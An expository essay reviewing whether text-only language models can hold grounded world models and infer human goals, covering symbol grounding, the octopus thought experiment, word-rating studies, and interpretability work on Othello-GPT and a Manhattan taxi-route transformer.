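# Grounded world models and text-only language models: what an agent needs to understand high-level human goals

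## The terms of the dispute

A text-only language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, without images, sensors or actions. Since these models began to hold conversations and write working software, researchers have disagreed about how much they can understand of the physical world and the people who use them. Some think a system must perceive and act before it can understand either, while others think text contains most of what a system needs, because people have written down so much of what they see, do and want. The disagreement matters in practice because people now give whole tasks to AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions, and an instruction seldom states everything the person wants.

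Suppose a robot in a home kitchen has watched someone make soup, and the cook then says "put everything back where it came from" and leaves the room. The robot has to know where things are, including those inside closed cupboards. It has to predict what its actions will do, for example that a half-full pot will slop if tipped and that a glass left half over the edge of a shelf will fall. It also needs a record of what the cook did, since nothing about a milk carton on the counter shows that it came from the fridge.

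The agent also has to know what the cook wants. The knife was clean when it came out of the drawer and is now covered in onion. The milk carton is empty. The olive oil was on the counter when the cook started only because somebody forgot to put it away at lunch. An agent that followed the instruction literally would put the dirty knife in the drawer, the empty carton in the fridge and the oil back on the counter, which hardly anyone who gives that instruction at home wants.

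### States, actions and predictions

Most of this problem has a standard vocabulary, which comes from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lays it out. The *state* is the full condition of the environment at a given moment: every object, where it is, how it is moving. An agent rarely sees all of it and works from *observations*, such as camera images. An *action* is whatever the agent does that may change the state. A *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and an action:

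P(next state | current state, action)

A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that the agent uses to pick its next action. Zhu writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of each action *a* given the task *g* and the history *h* of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The policy uses the history because the present view can leave out something the agent needs, as with the milk carton.

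Zhu pays much less attention to the task *g* than to the rest, assuming that somebody supplies it along with a reward function that scores progress towards it. Zhu also leaves *g* out of the basic transition model, assuming that the task doesn't affect what happens once the action is fixed. A glass that the robot knocks off the shelf falls in the same way whatever the robot was trying to do. This simplification is reasonable for explaining how agents predict and plan, but a robot with an exactly correct transition model still couldn't tell from it whether the knife should go in the drawer or the dishwasher.

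A text-only model's training procedure is defined without reference to states or actions. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes it, the model receives text as a series of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then estimates the probability of every possible next token. The training program compares that estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal settings to make that token more probable in that context. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it. After "she put the milk back in the", a well-trained model gives "fridge" a high probability and "oven" a low one.

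Both vocabularies can describe next-word prediction because people write about situations, actions and what happened next. As Zhu points out, learning to predict the next word can therefore also be practice in several other kinds of prediction. Completing "He dropped the glass on the tiles and it" requires predicting a consequence, as a transition model does, while completing "The pan was smoking, so she" requires choosing an action, as a policy does. Whether the result counts as a world model depends partly on experiments and partly on what one means by the term.

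### Two uses of "world model"

In the broadest sense, a world model is an internal representation that tracks the state of an environment and predicts how it changes, including in response to actions. Many researchers use the term for only the tracking or only the prediction.

For some, a world model is a representation of how things currently stand. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose neural network turns camera images into motor commands. The world is the real living room. The world model is something far simpler, the robot's place on a floor plan. Put the camera as α, the network's early processing as *f*, and a simple function that reads the network's internal activity as *g* (unrelated to Zhu's task). The network contains the floor plan φ if

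φ(world) = g(f(α(world)))

Going straight from the room to the floor plan gives the same answer as going through the camera, the network and the reading function. In experiments, the reading function is usually a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to test what information the activations contain.

Two conditions keep the definition from being too easy to satisfy. The reading function has to be simple, since a complicated one could work out the floor plan itself. And the model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the floor plan directly from the camera image; otherwise the information was already easy to extract from the data, and the network did not have to learn it. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the ability to simulate the results of actions out of the definition. They also do not accept good performance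 as proof, because a lookup table could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe without modelling the game.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to start the company AMI Labs, emphasizes prediction. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation published by LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun describes a world model as taking the state of the world and an action the agent imagines, and predicting the state that would result. This is the transition model again. An agent with such a model can plan by setting a target state and searching for a series of actions that leads to it. The kitchen robot could work out, without moving either pot, that the large one has to go into the cupboard before the small one.

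An agent can represent the current state of the world well but predict changes poorly, or the reverse. A robot with a perfect map of the kitchen may be unable to predict what happens when it pulls the bottom bowl out of a stack. A video generator may produce convincing futures but lose track of whatever is out of sight. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, stresses this second weakness. Given a picture of a closed cupboard, a video generator might show the door opening on plausible plates that may not be the ones inside. The paper draws a similar distinction between models for understanding and models for predicting, and argues that understanding should come first, with prediction as a way to test and refine it.

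Fei-Fei Li, founder of the startup World Labs, divides the field differently again. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Li calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today" and sorts the systems by their output. A renderer produces images for people to look at. A simulator produces states, with geometry and physics that hold up when a person or a program interacts with them. A planner produces actions. Li expects the three kinds to merge because a model that can draw a cup from any angle, for example, ought in principle to be able to predict what happens when something pushes it and to guide a hand to pick it up.

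These categories do not match LeCun's usage. LeCun's world model is roughly Li's simulator. Li's planner is what Zhu calls a policy and contrasts with a world model. Renderers fit LeCun's usage worst, since LeCun holds that a system should predict in an abstract representation rather than in pixels. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes LeCun's complaint that the term "is quickly becoming a buzzword", and observes that definitions often depend on what the speaker hopes to build. The claim that language models "have no world model" therefore means little until the speaker picks a definition, since it could be true if the term means a simulator but false if it means a map.

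Li and LeCun agree that text is not enough, though LeCun says so more bluntly. In April 2026, he told an audience that systems built on language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with software agents that now work for days on loosely defined engineering problems, if it is meant to cover all agents. A defender could reply, as Li and colleagues do, that success at a task does not reveal what kind of mechanism produced it.

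### Grounding and embodiment

Two further terms, *grounding* and *embodiment*, often appear together. Grounding is a dependable link between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world it stands for, made through perception, action or some other causal route. Embodiment means having a physical or simulated body through which an agent perceives and changes its surroundings. The symbol grounding problem, which predates language models, is the question of how symbols could mean anything to a system that has access only to other symbols.

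Grounding and embodiment can occur separately. A camera on a kitchen wall, wired to a program that switches on an internal marker whenever the kettle is in view, has a grounded state for "kettle" but no body. A robot arm that replays a recorded movement labelled "lift kettle" has a body but no such state, so if someone swaps the kettle for a jar of flour, it lifts the flour. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of grounding in the literature and treat the link between an internal state and what it refers to as the central one. They argue that neither a body nor images are necessary or sufficient for that link. Anyone who thinks language models need bodies therefore has to explain whether a body provides the link itself or something else, such as practice in predicting the effects of actions.

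### From the instruction to the goal

The same robot could work in a studio where a photographer is shooting a cookbook. The photographer cooks the same soup with the same movements and says the same sentence, but wants to take the opening picture again, so this time the bottle of oil should go back to its spot on the counter, to the centimetre. The objects and the physics are the same as at home, but the *high-level goal* has changed. A high-level goal is what the person ultimately wants from the activity, as opposed to the single steps or the literal instruction. At home, the goal was probably a kitchen in which the next person can find things and start cooking.

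The robot might work out the difference by *inverse planning*, which means inferring a person's goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Somebody who wipes the worktop while the soup simmers probably wants a clean kitchen, while somebody who measures the distance from the bottle to the edge of the counter probably has a goal other than tidiness. The inference also depends on a *prior over goals*, which is how probable the robot considers each goal before it observes any action. In a private home, tidying up has a much higher prior probability than restoring a photograph.

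It helps if the home is a *shared environment*, where the agent and the person both perceive and act, and each can observe what the other does. A cook who is still in the room can see the robot taking an oniony knife to the drawer and stop it. A model that reads about the evening afterwards gets no such correction.

### Three questions

Arguments about whether AI "understands" people tend to conflate three questions: whether the agent models the world, whether it knows what the person wants, and whether it acts on that knowledge.

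A robot that does not notice the cook moving the stool, and then trips over it, has failed at modelling the world. A second robot tracks every object and predicts every grasp correctly, but puts the dirty knife in the drawer because it took the sentence literally. Better cameras and a better physics model would not help, because the robot misunderstood the cook. A third robot could say where the knife should go if asked, but does not act on that knowledge. Its designers trained its policy with a reward for each object it returned to its recorded starting place, so it also puts the knife in the drawer.

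An agent can also understand what a person wants but be wrong about the person's surroundings. The cook could describe the mess to a text-only model and get sensible advice (wash the knife, throw away the carton, put the oil in the cupboard), but the model would have no way to detect that the cupboard is already full.

The line between modelling the world and knowing what a person wants is not perfectly sharp. A complete description of a kitchen would include the cook's wishes, and the definition that Li and colleagues propose expressly allows a world model of somebody's state of mind. But an agent can check where the knife is by opening the drawer, and it has no equally direct way to check what the cook wants. The Shanghai team, writing about models of social systems, cautions that preferences and intentions are only partly observable and may depend on contestable theoretical assumptions.

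### "Text-only" in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 are no longer text-only. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a model that reads detailed images, operates computers and software tools, and can manipulate environments in robotics. Google DeepMind (2026) lists text, images, video and audio as inputs to Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for reasoning about physical scenes, though its output is still text. *Vision-language-action models* go further, taking images and instructions as input and producing actions. Engineers usually build them from a pretrained vision-language model. Text-only models are therefore at one end of a range, and findings about them do not automatically apply to the assistants people use.

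Researchers still study text-only models because comparing them with closely related models trained on images can show what the images contribute. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, compared two sizes of Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 with the Llama 3.2 Vision models, which Meta built from them by adding a vision component and training further on images with text. They gave both kinds of model the same written questions without pictures, so any difference had to come from training rather than from what the models saw during the test. There is still some doubt about whether images caused any difference, because the vision models are larger (11 billion parameters against 8 billion, and 90 billion against 70 billion) and their extra training included more text as well as images.

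## Whether text alone can give words their meaning

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He had in mind the AI programs of the time, which stored facts as symbols and combined them by rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. Such a program might contain the symbol MILK and a rule linking it to FRIDGE, but only the programmer knew what milk was.

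Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Harnad's thought experiment, in which a learner who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition is a string of unfamiliar characters, and looking those up only produces more of them. Ordinary readers can use a dictionary because they already know what some of its words stand for. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn how to recognise a zebra from the phrase "striped horse". Most words can therefore get their meaning from other words, provided that a few are connected to the world in some other way.

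The argument's two premises are that the system has only symbols and their relations to each other to work with, and that no number of such relations connects a symbol to something outside the set. If both are true, whatever meaning the symbols have comes from the people who interpret them.

Language models work with lists of numbers instead of discrete symbols, and training adjusts those numbers to reflect how people use each word. The lists for "fridge" and "freezer" end up close together because the two words appear in similar sentences. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the difficulty remains, since closeness between two lists is still a relation between representations. They call this version the vector grounding problem.

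Harnad's own solution was to tie symbols to stored sensory traces of how things look and to detectors for the features that distinguish one category from another. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only links one internal representation to another. A camera image of a kettle is also a list of numbers, and we still need to explain what makes it an image of a kettle.

### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models. In their story, two English speakers shipwrecked on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus does not understand its own messages. They define meaning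 as a relation between an expression and a communicative intent, which is whatever the speaker is trying to get across. Their premise is that a learner who sees only the form of messages cannot work out the intents behind them.

The story supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked a question about concrete objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. A defender of the story could reply that the octopus had only two people's conversations to learn from, while a language model has read about levers, rope and probably catapults. That difference is fair, but a defender who relies on it concedes that the octopus failed because it had too little text.

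The other claim is that the octopus would mean nothing by its messages even if it never made a mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the story in this stronger form, in which the castaways might never notice the switch. The octopus's messages then couldn't be evidence for or against the claim, so whether one accepts it depends on what one thinks meaning is.

The octopus lacks current information about the island, and this matters in practice. If a castaway asks whether any coconuts are left on the far beach, it can only send a likely answer. The text-only adviser had the same problem with the full cupboard. But a human pen friend in another country would also have to guess, and we wouldn't conclude that the pen friend doesn't know what "coconut" means.

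Yonatan Bisk and colleagues made a broader argument the same year in *Experience Grounds Language*. They described five widening "world scopes" from which a system might learn: small text collections, the written internet, perception, action with a body, and social life. The body can be virtual, as Ma and Narayanan (2026) note in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. Bisk and colleagues start from the premise that people rarely write down what every reader already knows from seeing, handling things and dealing with others, so a learner confined to text will miss it. Researchers can test this premise, unlike the claim about the perfect octopus, because it implies that a text-only model's knowledge should have gaps where sensation and movement matter most.

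### Three replies

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they learned the word from a community whose use of it goes back to actual elms. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a model learns from has the same kind of history, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

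On this view the octopus's "coconut" can refer to coconuts, since it picked the signal up from people who eat them. But on some externalist accounts, anyone who borrows a word must intend to use it as the lenders do, and the octopus may not even realise that the signals mean anything. A language model has at least read a great deal about words and what they stand for, but whether it has intentions is disputed. The reply also establishes rather little, since reference is only one part of the larger question, as Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge. The person who says "elm" still can't find one in a wood. Similarly, a kitchen robot's word "whisk" might refer to whisks even if the robot hands the cook a ladle when asked for one.

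Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state needs more than a history of use to be about something. It must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long and indirect chain, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because carrying that information was useful. Text meets the information condition because people who live in the world write about it. People depend on similarly indirect chains for most of what they know about quarks and ancient cities, but a text-only model depends on them for everything.

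Their main argument for the usefulness condition concerns fine-tuning, the further training a chatbot gets after it has learned to predict text. When fine-tuning favours accurate answers, it preserves internal states that help the model give them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. They argue more tentatively that text prediction alone can sometimes have the same effect, mainly in tightly constrained domains such as board games, where a model that tracks the board predicts the next move better.

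The octopus in the original story only copies patterns, so on this account it probably meets the first condition but may not meet the second. If the castaways also reported whether each catapult worked, and the octopus kept the habits of thought that led to working ones, its states would persist because they track something about wood and rope, even though it has never touched either. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion that a body is unnecessary follows from cases like this. So does their conclusion that a body is insufficient, since connecting a language model to a robot changes nothing if the robot's successes and failures never shape the model's internal states.

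Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that the link between representations and things in the world is the right target, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more elaborate causal chains make no difference. This objection is partly misplaced, because Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly do not claim that grounded states amount to understanding. They also raise the possibility that a model's states might be about the world but divide it up differently from human concepts, because its training rewarded different distinctions. For an agent that serves people, this possibility matters more than the objection, because a robot could have a well-grounded state for "tidy" that doesn't quite match what the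 cook means by the word.

Ma and Narayanan focus on intelligence instead of meaning. They define an intelligent agent as one that has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, and take the fluency of language models as proof, but that the other three abilities do need it. To be motivated, an agent must rank some states of its environment above others, and correlations between symbols don't provide that ranking. To understand causes, it must act and observe the results. To learn from experience, it must be able to tell whether things went better or worse. They say none of this requires a physical body, because an agent in a digital environment can act, get feedback and improve. As an example, they imagine a language model with tools, files and web access that tries to earn a set amount of money by selling code fixes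 and small programs, with a person helping it past bot checks.

Their account gives a different answer at each stage of the octopus story. The octopus can only predict while it eavesdrops, but once it cuts the cable it acts on its surroundings, because each message it sends changes what comes back. It could then learn which messages make a castaway go and look under a palm tree. Ma and Narayanan take no position on whether text alone can provide grounding, and they say their argument works either way.

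Ma and Narayanan's conclusion depends heavily on definitions, as they acknowledge. They define embodiment as presence in the physical world, while Bisk and colleagues accept virtual bodies, so they disagree less than it seems. Ma and Narayanan also concede that although intuition for how objects behave could in principle be learned from recordings, sensory experience with a body may be the only practical way to get it. This hardly matters for an agent that sells software, but a robot carrying a half-full pot needs that intuition, which they treat as inessential to intelligence.

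### Comparing word ratings

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words on numerical scales, such as how pleasant "flower" is, how strongly they experience it by smell, and how much they experience it through actions of the hand. Giving a language model the same questions directly tests whether text omits bodily knowledge. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, did this for about 4,442 words with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The scales covered seven dimensions not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as pleasantness, arousal and size, as well as six sensory dimensions and five for actions of different body parts. At first the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question from how "you" experience a word to how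 "human beings" do.

The models' ratings matched people's most closely on the general dimensions, less closely on the sensory ones, and usually least closely on movement. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported how the two OpenAI models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The median correlation on the general dimensions was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4, compared with 0.35 and 0.57 on the sensory and motor dimensions. Both models reached about 0.9 for pleasantness, but for actions of the foot and leg GPT-3.5 reached 0.38 and GPT-4 reached 0.58.

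Averages can hide how much people differ, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agree with each other. On the general dimensions, they found no evidence that the model agreed less in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4. This is roughly the pattern Bisk and colleagues would predict.

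Sensory experience may not be what language models are missing. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human sensory and motor ratings of words, without using any sensors. For English words, the correlation between the model's pattern of word similarities and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.577, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. Its ratings for "shouter", for example, were fairly even across senses and actions before training, but afterward they peaked for hearing and mouth actions, much like the human ratings.

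When Wu and colleagues instead trained the model on sensory knowledge in the form of questions and answers, its ratings barely improved. The score evidently depends a good deal on whether the model has learned to express what it knows as a rating, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. A high score is also weak evidence of sensory experience, because a person born without a sense of smell could study other people's ratings and learn to predict well how strongly they associate "bakery" with smell.

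Newer models also do much better on the senses without such special training. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) had 21 models rate 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions. The strongest models had sensory correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. The sensory score of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from -0.16 in the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.73 in the 70-billion one. Both versions are text-only, so the improvement did not come from images. Ratings of movement did not improve with size in the same way, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 for the senses but only 0.12 for movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may be weak on movement because people seldom describe their movements in words, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

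### When nobody names the dimension

Chlapanis and colleagues focused mainly on abstract words, such as "justice" or "adventure", which have no single thing to point at. According to theories of grounded cognition, people understand these words through remembered sensations, feelings and social situations. To test whether models do something similar, the researchers repeated two experiments in which people had listed what a word brought to mind.

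In the first experiment, each model listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: things one can sense, internal states and emotions, social situations, and verbal associations. For each category, the researchers checked whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model. The score was the average of the four correlations. The best model scored about 0.38, while the estimated agreement between two groups of people was about 0.97. The second experiment used 235 abstract words and different categories, and the best score was 0.37, compared with a human figure of 0.92.

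Models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often. Internal states and emotions made up 32.5% of people's answers, 13.5% of answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 7.6% of answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's answers and between 44% and 49% of answers from the three models.

The same models did far better when the question named the dimension, as in "I relate this word with human emotion", and asked for a rating from 1 to 7. The table gives results for five of them.

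| Model | Training input | Listing properties | Rating, all dimensions | Rating, senses | Rating, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Text | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | Text | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | Text and images | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Text and images | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text and images | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
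| Human ceiling | | 0.97 | 0.87 | | |

The two tasks used different words, which could have caused the difference, so Chlapanis and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 93 words and three categories that the tasks shared. The 21 models averaged 78% of the human ceiling for rating and 32% for listing.

The contrast suggests that the models have much of the information about how abstract words connect to feelings and sensations, but do not use it as people do when answering open questions. A model asked how strongly "forgiveness" relates to emotion will give a sensible number, but when asked only what comes to mind, it is more likely than a person to offer related vocabulary. This matters for an agent because a person who says "make the place feel welcoming" does not specify which feelings and sensations to consider.

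Chlapanis and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. When they asked for 12 properties instead of four, the share of emotional properties was still about half the human rate or less. Telling models to recall moments when they had "personally experienced" the word made the answers of all three tested models less like people's. Telling them to write whatever an ordinary person would think of first helped two of the three, but the best result was only 0.34. The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot seems to be part of the cause. Without it, Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 instead of 0.36, although it produced even more verbal associations. However, this base model needed extra worked examples to do the task at all, and those examples can sway the answers.

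I would not take the size of the gap between 0.38 and 0.97 at face value. The listing task, unlike the rating task, needs a coder to sort free answers into categories, and two of the researchers who sorted the same answers independently agreed only 69% of the time. The human ceiling does not include such disagreement, so it is probably too high a target for the models. Coding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models matched people about as well as they matched one another on concrete words, but matched one another much better than they matched people on abstract words. Still, the best model score on concrete words was only 0.53, against a human 0.92, which suggests that some of the shortfall comes from the task rather than from abstract meaning itself.

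### What images add

If text leaves out sensory knowledge, training on images should help, and Xu and colleagues found some support for this. They compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and PaLM with Gemini. The older model in each pair had learned from text alone, and the newer one from both text and images. The newer models improved most on the dimensions that people associate with vision. How strongly people associate a dimension with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini.

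Xu and colleagues say the evidence is correlational, and the companies changed much else between those models. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, and found that it performed comparably to GPT-4. They say this supports their finding that models still struggle with the senses and movement, but it also makes GPT-4's advantage harder to attribute to images. GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images, had a correlation of -0.08 with people on the visual dimension before Wu and colleagues trained it further.

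Closer comparisons have mostly not favored models with vision. Zhihui Yang and colleagues, in the 2025 paper *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, tested 30 models with more than 1,700 questions about the five external senses and bodily sensation. Models with vision did no better than text-only ones, and the models did worse on visual knowledge than on the other senses. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two text-only Qwen3 models with vision versions of the same size. The vision versions scored slightly lower on listing properties (by 0.02 and 0.10) and also scored lower on rating, where the larger text-only model scored 0.70 and its vision version 0.52. The models in each pair may also differ in their other training, so these results cannot show that images do harm, but they make it hard to argue that adding images is a reliable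 fix.

One reason may be that captioned photographs teach a model which words go with which pixels, but people have already described most of what photographs show in writing. Pictures also show little of what it takes to lift a cast-iron pan. If text lacks something important, the weak movement scores are better evidence of what it is than the sensory scores, and they suggest that it involves action. However, none of these studies gave a model anything to act on.

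### Understanding

Whether these findings bear on "understanding" depends on which claim about understanding is meant. The rating studies cannot settle the octopus argument, because an octopus with enough messages to learn from might rate "coconut" as people do, and Bender and Koller would still say that it meant nothing by the word. A low score would not count against Mandelkern and Linzen's view of reference either, since someone can refer to elms while knowing almost nothing about them. The studies also do not measure whether a model has experiences, because the questions are about other people's experiences.

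There is fairly strong evidence that text contains much of people's sensory and emotional knowledge. Large text-only models recover a lot of what people say about how things look, sound and feel. They match people most closely on matters such as whether a thing is pleasant or upsetting, which is encouraging for a system that has to work out what somebody wants. Xu and colleagues note that people born blind have concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people, so people may be able to learn through language about things they cannot perceive directly. However, blind people also have touch, hearing and a lifetime of acting in the world, so the comparison does not show that language alone would be enough.

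Word ratings are also weak evidence of competence. A model may correctly rate "whisk" as something people experience mainly through the hand without being able to control a whisk. It may also predict that people find a clean kitchen pleasant without detecting that a particular cook wants the flour left out. Researchers have to test a model on situations instead of single words to find out whether it can track a situation as it changes.

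## What text prediction recovers of the world

A story might begin with someone putting a cake in the oven and then taking a long phone call. To continue the story well, a program has to keep track of the cake, even if no sentence has mentioned it for a page. Smoke should be a likely next event after any of the many openings that leave the cake in a hot oven, but not after one in which the cook forgot to turn the oven on. In general, a perfect predictor has to distinguish histories that make different later text probable, and it can merge histories that give all later text the same probabilities without predicting any worse. The merged groups correspond to the states of the process that produces the text, insofar as those states ever affect the text.

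Learning to predict text could force a model to represent the world, mainly because what comes next often depends on the state of the world the text describes. The text often leaves that state uncertain, so the best a predictor can do is to keep a probability for each possible state and revise it with every new token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, do this. A weighted sum of the network's internal activity was enough to recover the probabilities. These probabilities also carried information about the whole future of the sequence, although training had rewarded only predicting the next token.

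However, the argument is about perfect prediction, and a nearly perfect predictor may have learned almost nothing about the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picked columns at random and kept no record of the board would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

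Researchers therefore also look inside the network. The best-known early case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on 20 million random but legal games of the board game Othello (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent World Representations*). Its input was only a list of the squares played in each game, yet its top prediction was an illegal move just 0.01% of the time. A probe could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

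A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To check, the researchers changed the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour, then let the network finish its calculation. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board.

One weakness was that the probe was itself a small neural network, and linear probes did badly. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes do work when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board layout.

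### Taxis in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that depended only on a model's outputs. They turned New York taxi data into a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. Each training example was a ride, written as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions such as "N", "NE" and "E". Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with distances slightly altered to imitate traffic, and some from 91 million random walks.

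All the models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time between places that were never paired in its training data. A probe of the random-walk model identified the taxi's current intersection 99% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models merge and separate histories correctly. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner with the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both, and a model with a coherent map should accept them in both cases. On this *compression* test, where 1 is perfect, the random-walk model scored only 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 or less. A second test checked whether the models distinguished different places. The random-walk model was almost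 perfect, while the others scored below 0.4.

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model seemed to be using. They generated 6,400 rides and added a street only when the real streets could not explain a ride. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They argued that random errors alone could not account for this, because when they inserted such errors into correct rides at the same rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan.

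Finally, Vafa and colleagues forced the taxis to take detours. When they replaced 10% of turns, fewer than one in ten rides from the two shortest-route models remained valid. The random-walk model did much better, but when they replaced 75% of turns, its success rate fell to 74% for random detours and 51% for detours chosen to be as unexpected as possible. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

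### Looking inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the same random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a direction in the network's internal space that marks the intersection. Using these directions, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides.

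They then tested whether the model used the markers. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the marker for its real position and added the marker for a different corner, also one move from the destination but in another direction. If the model relied on the markers, it should choose the move that would be right from the false position. It did so in 93% of 200 sampled cases, compared with 8% when they used the markers of random intersections. The model also represented the streets. When the researchers inserted a marker and a move, the marker that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77% of streets, and the correct marker was among the top five for 93%.

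The model keeps a running estimate of its position based on its own recent positions, rather than working it out from the whole list of turns each time. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing those past positions cut the accuracy of its current position estimate from 99.8% to 14.8%.

A separate mechanism, which Beckmann and colleagues call the *goal compass*, represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. The position marker makes legal turns more likely, and the compass favours those that lead towards the goal. When the researchers set the compass to a direction of their choice, the taxi drove that way. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but for the longest trips the share of rides that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. The taxi could still follow the streets but no longer had anywhere to go. (The destination was the second item in every ride,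 so the model never had to work out where a passenger wanted to go.)

The failures come from the way the network stores the map. It fits more than 4,500 markers into a space where 244 dimensions hold most of the variation, so the markers overlap and activating one partly activates others, which researchers call *superposition*. Normally the marker for the taxi's true position is by far the most active. But when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, that signal weakens and the noise grows, and the marker for a wrong intersection can become the most active. The model then picks a turn that is legal at that intersection but may be illegal at the real one.

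Many such mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar markers. Beckmann and colleagues call this tendency *affordance packing*. A taxi that confuses two ordinary crossroads still makes a legal turn, and can then use its memory of recent positions to correct the mistake.

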